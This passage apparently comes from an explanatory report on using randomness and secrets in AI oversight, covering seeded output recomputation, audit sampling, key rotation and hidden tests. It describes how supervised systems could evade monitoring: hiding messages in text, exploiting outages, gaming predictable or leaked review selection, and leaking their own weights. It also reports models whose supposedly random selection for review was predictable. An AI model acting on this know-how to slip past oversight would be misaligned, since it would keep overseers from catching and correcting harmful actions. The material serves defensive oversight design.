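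The scheme still depends on a key, and anyone who steals it can predict every later decision. An overseer could also generate many keys and keep one that produces convenient choices, but this doesn't work if each calculation includes a beacon value released after the key is published.

### Recomputing a model's output

A language model's answers also depend on random numbers. Someone who controls the server could use this randomness to hide messages in ordinary-looking text, or could substitute a cheaper model to save money. Recording the seed removes most of this freedom, because a checker with the same model, prompt and seed should get almost the same tokens.

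Small differences appear even when nobody has cheated. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. The order depends on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model was given the same prompt 1,000 times and produced 80 different outputs, even though it was set to always choose its most likely token.

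Karvonen and colleagues' method allows for these differences. For each token, the checker computes what the recorded seed should have produced and measures how close the actual token came to being chosen. In tests on models with up to 30 billion parameters, more than 98 percent of tokens matched exactly. For the two smaller models, the method reliably detected a wrong seed or a heavily compressed model within 100 to 500 tokens, but subtler changes took thousands. With the largest model and a mixture of hardware, the basic method could not reliably detect a small change in temperature.

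Rinberg and colleagues applied this approach to the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that define it. They estimate that an intruder who hides a one-terabyte model in one terabyte of daily traffic would need more than 200 days to get it out, instead of about one.

Other researchers have tried to make the match exact:

- *EigenAI* (2026) reports identical results in all 10,000 runs on two machines with the same type of chip. A different type of chip gave slightly different numbers.
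- *LLM-42* (2026) replays short stretches of output and corrects any mismatch before the user sees the text.
- *ReplayAudit* (2026) covers training instead of answers. It exactly reproduced 2,100 steps of fine-tuning on models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

Replaying a model's run exactly requires extensive records. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what must be recorded, including the model version, the exact prompt, the software versions, the chips and the other requests in the same batch, and warns that even a complete record doesn't guarantee a match. A cryptographic proof would let a checker confirm the result without the model's weights. But in *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), running a 70-billion-parameter model once and proving the result took about 13.9 hours, though checking the proof took 46 seconds.

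Recomputation needs the model's weights, so outsiders can't check a closed model without the company's help. It also shows only that the expected model produced the text. If the model itself is the source of the harm, its output will still match the recomputation. Rinberg and colleagues say their scheme offers no protection if the model's intended behaviour includes leaking its own weights.

### When the source fails

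A failed source of randomness does the most damage when systems keep using it as if it were working. Linux now makes programs wait for a proper seed, and health tests can stop a generator that gets stuck. Similarly, NoCherry's servers reject a commitment that arrives too late instead of using a different beacon value. This rule can also reject commitments that were sent immediately. When the software relied on a public relay for the beacon's latest round, the servers accepted only 70 percent of them. Checking the local clock as well raised that to 97 percent.

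Overseers have to decide what the supervised system may do while the random draw is unavailable. If it can carry on without review, it benefits from any outage it can cause. Making it stop, or having people review everything it does in the meantime, removes that benefit, but accidental outages then halt work or add to the reviewers' workload.

### Keeping the draw away from the model

Ezaki and colleagues also had models make the draw themselves. They told four models to send about 1 percent of customer requests, chosen at random, to a human reviewer. In one batch of 1,008 requests, GPT-6 Sol selected a plausible number, 17, but all of them were among the 18 requests whose identifiers fell in the lowest 1 percent of the range. A customer who knew this pattern and could choose the identifier could avoid review. In an earlier batch of the same size, the other three models each selected between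 zero and four requests.

The models did much better when the researchers put a random number in each request. Each of the four followed the number in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases, although only six of the numbers called for a review. Ezaki and colleagues conclude that trusted code should generate the random numbers. Overseers can also let the code make the selection itself, so that no model has to follow the number correctly.

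Such a program can be short enough for a person to read in full. But a separate program offers little protection if the supervised system has a password to the machine the program runs on.

### Replacing secrets on a schedule

Many of the weak keys in earlier sections did harm for years because nobody replaced them. The League of Entropy's *Q1 Resharing ceremony and maintenance* is part of a plan to renew drand's key shares every quarter of 2026. The members get new shares while the public key stays the same, so users don't have to change anything. A thief who has stolen too few shares to reconstruct the key by the end of one quarter has to start again in the next.

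Overseers can replace passwords, flags and audit seeds too. If they change a password every 30 days, someone who steals it at a random moment can use it for 15 days on average. If they roll an audit seed only after the list of items to audit has closed, a thief has no time to use it.

Replacing secrets regularly works only if someone knows where each one is in use and removes the old one, which the owners of the forgotten email keys had not done. It doesn't help if the supervised system can read the new password in the same place as the old one, or if a new test is of a kind that models have learned to recognise.

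### Oversight that survives disclosure

Some forms of oversight still work when the supervised system has full details of them. One is reviewing everything, which leaves no secret sample to leak. Rinberg and colleagues note that the choice of which answers to check has to be unpredictable only if the checker doesn't verify them all. A model can process finished text 3 to 10 times as fast as it can write it, so recomputing every answer might take an extra 10 to 33 percent of the computing power.

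At five minutes per transcript, a person would need more than 800 hours to read all 10,000, but only about eight to read a sample of 100. Automated monitors can check every transcript quickly, but an AI system that has learned their rules may be able to do harm without breaking them.

Overseers can also publish the review rate and keep only the selection secret, but publishing a low rate reveals how small the risk of getting caught is. At 1 percent, a harmful action worth G to whoever takes it has a negative expected payoff only if the penalty for getting caught is more than 99 times G. A company might face a fine that large, but it is unclear what would count as a penalty for a model, or whether the threat would affect its behaviour.

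Overseers should check every irreversible action, such as deleting a database, and review routine work at random. They can also restrict what the system can do. A system with no access to the database can't delete it, however well it understands the rules, but it also can't do useful work there.

### Should overseers rely on secrets at all?

There is a good case for avoiding secrets altogether, since they can leak unnoticed and secrecy keeps out people who might find mistakes. Following Kerckhoffs's principle strictly would mean designing oversight as if the supervised system had already read every document about it.

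Without hidden tests, overseers would lose one of their few ways of learning how a system behaves when it has no sign that it is being tested. A secret can also add protection to other safeguards. Suppose open controls stop 90 percent of harmful actions and hidden checks catch half of the rest, for a total of 95 percent. If the secret leaks, the total falls to 90 percent. If the overseer had relied on the hidden checks alone, the total would fall from 50 percent to zero.

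This reasoning assumes that the two safeguards don't fail together. Juniper expected its second generator to protect customers from any weakness in Dual_EC_DRBG, but a shared counter disabled that protection. The benefit also disappears if overseers relax the open controls because they rely on the hidden checks to catch the rest. To avoid this, they can require the open controls to be good enough without the hidden checks, at the 90 percent figure in this example. If a hidden check catches something, they should find out why the open controls missed it.
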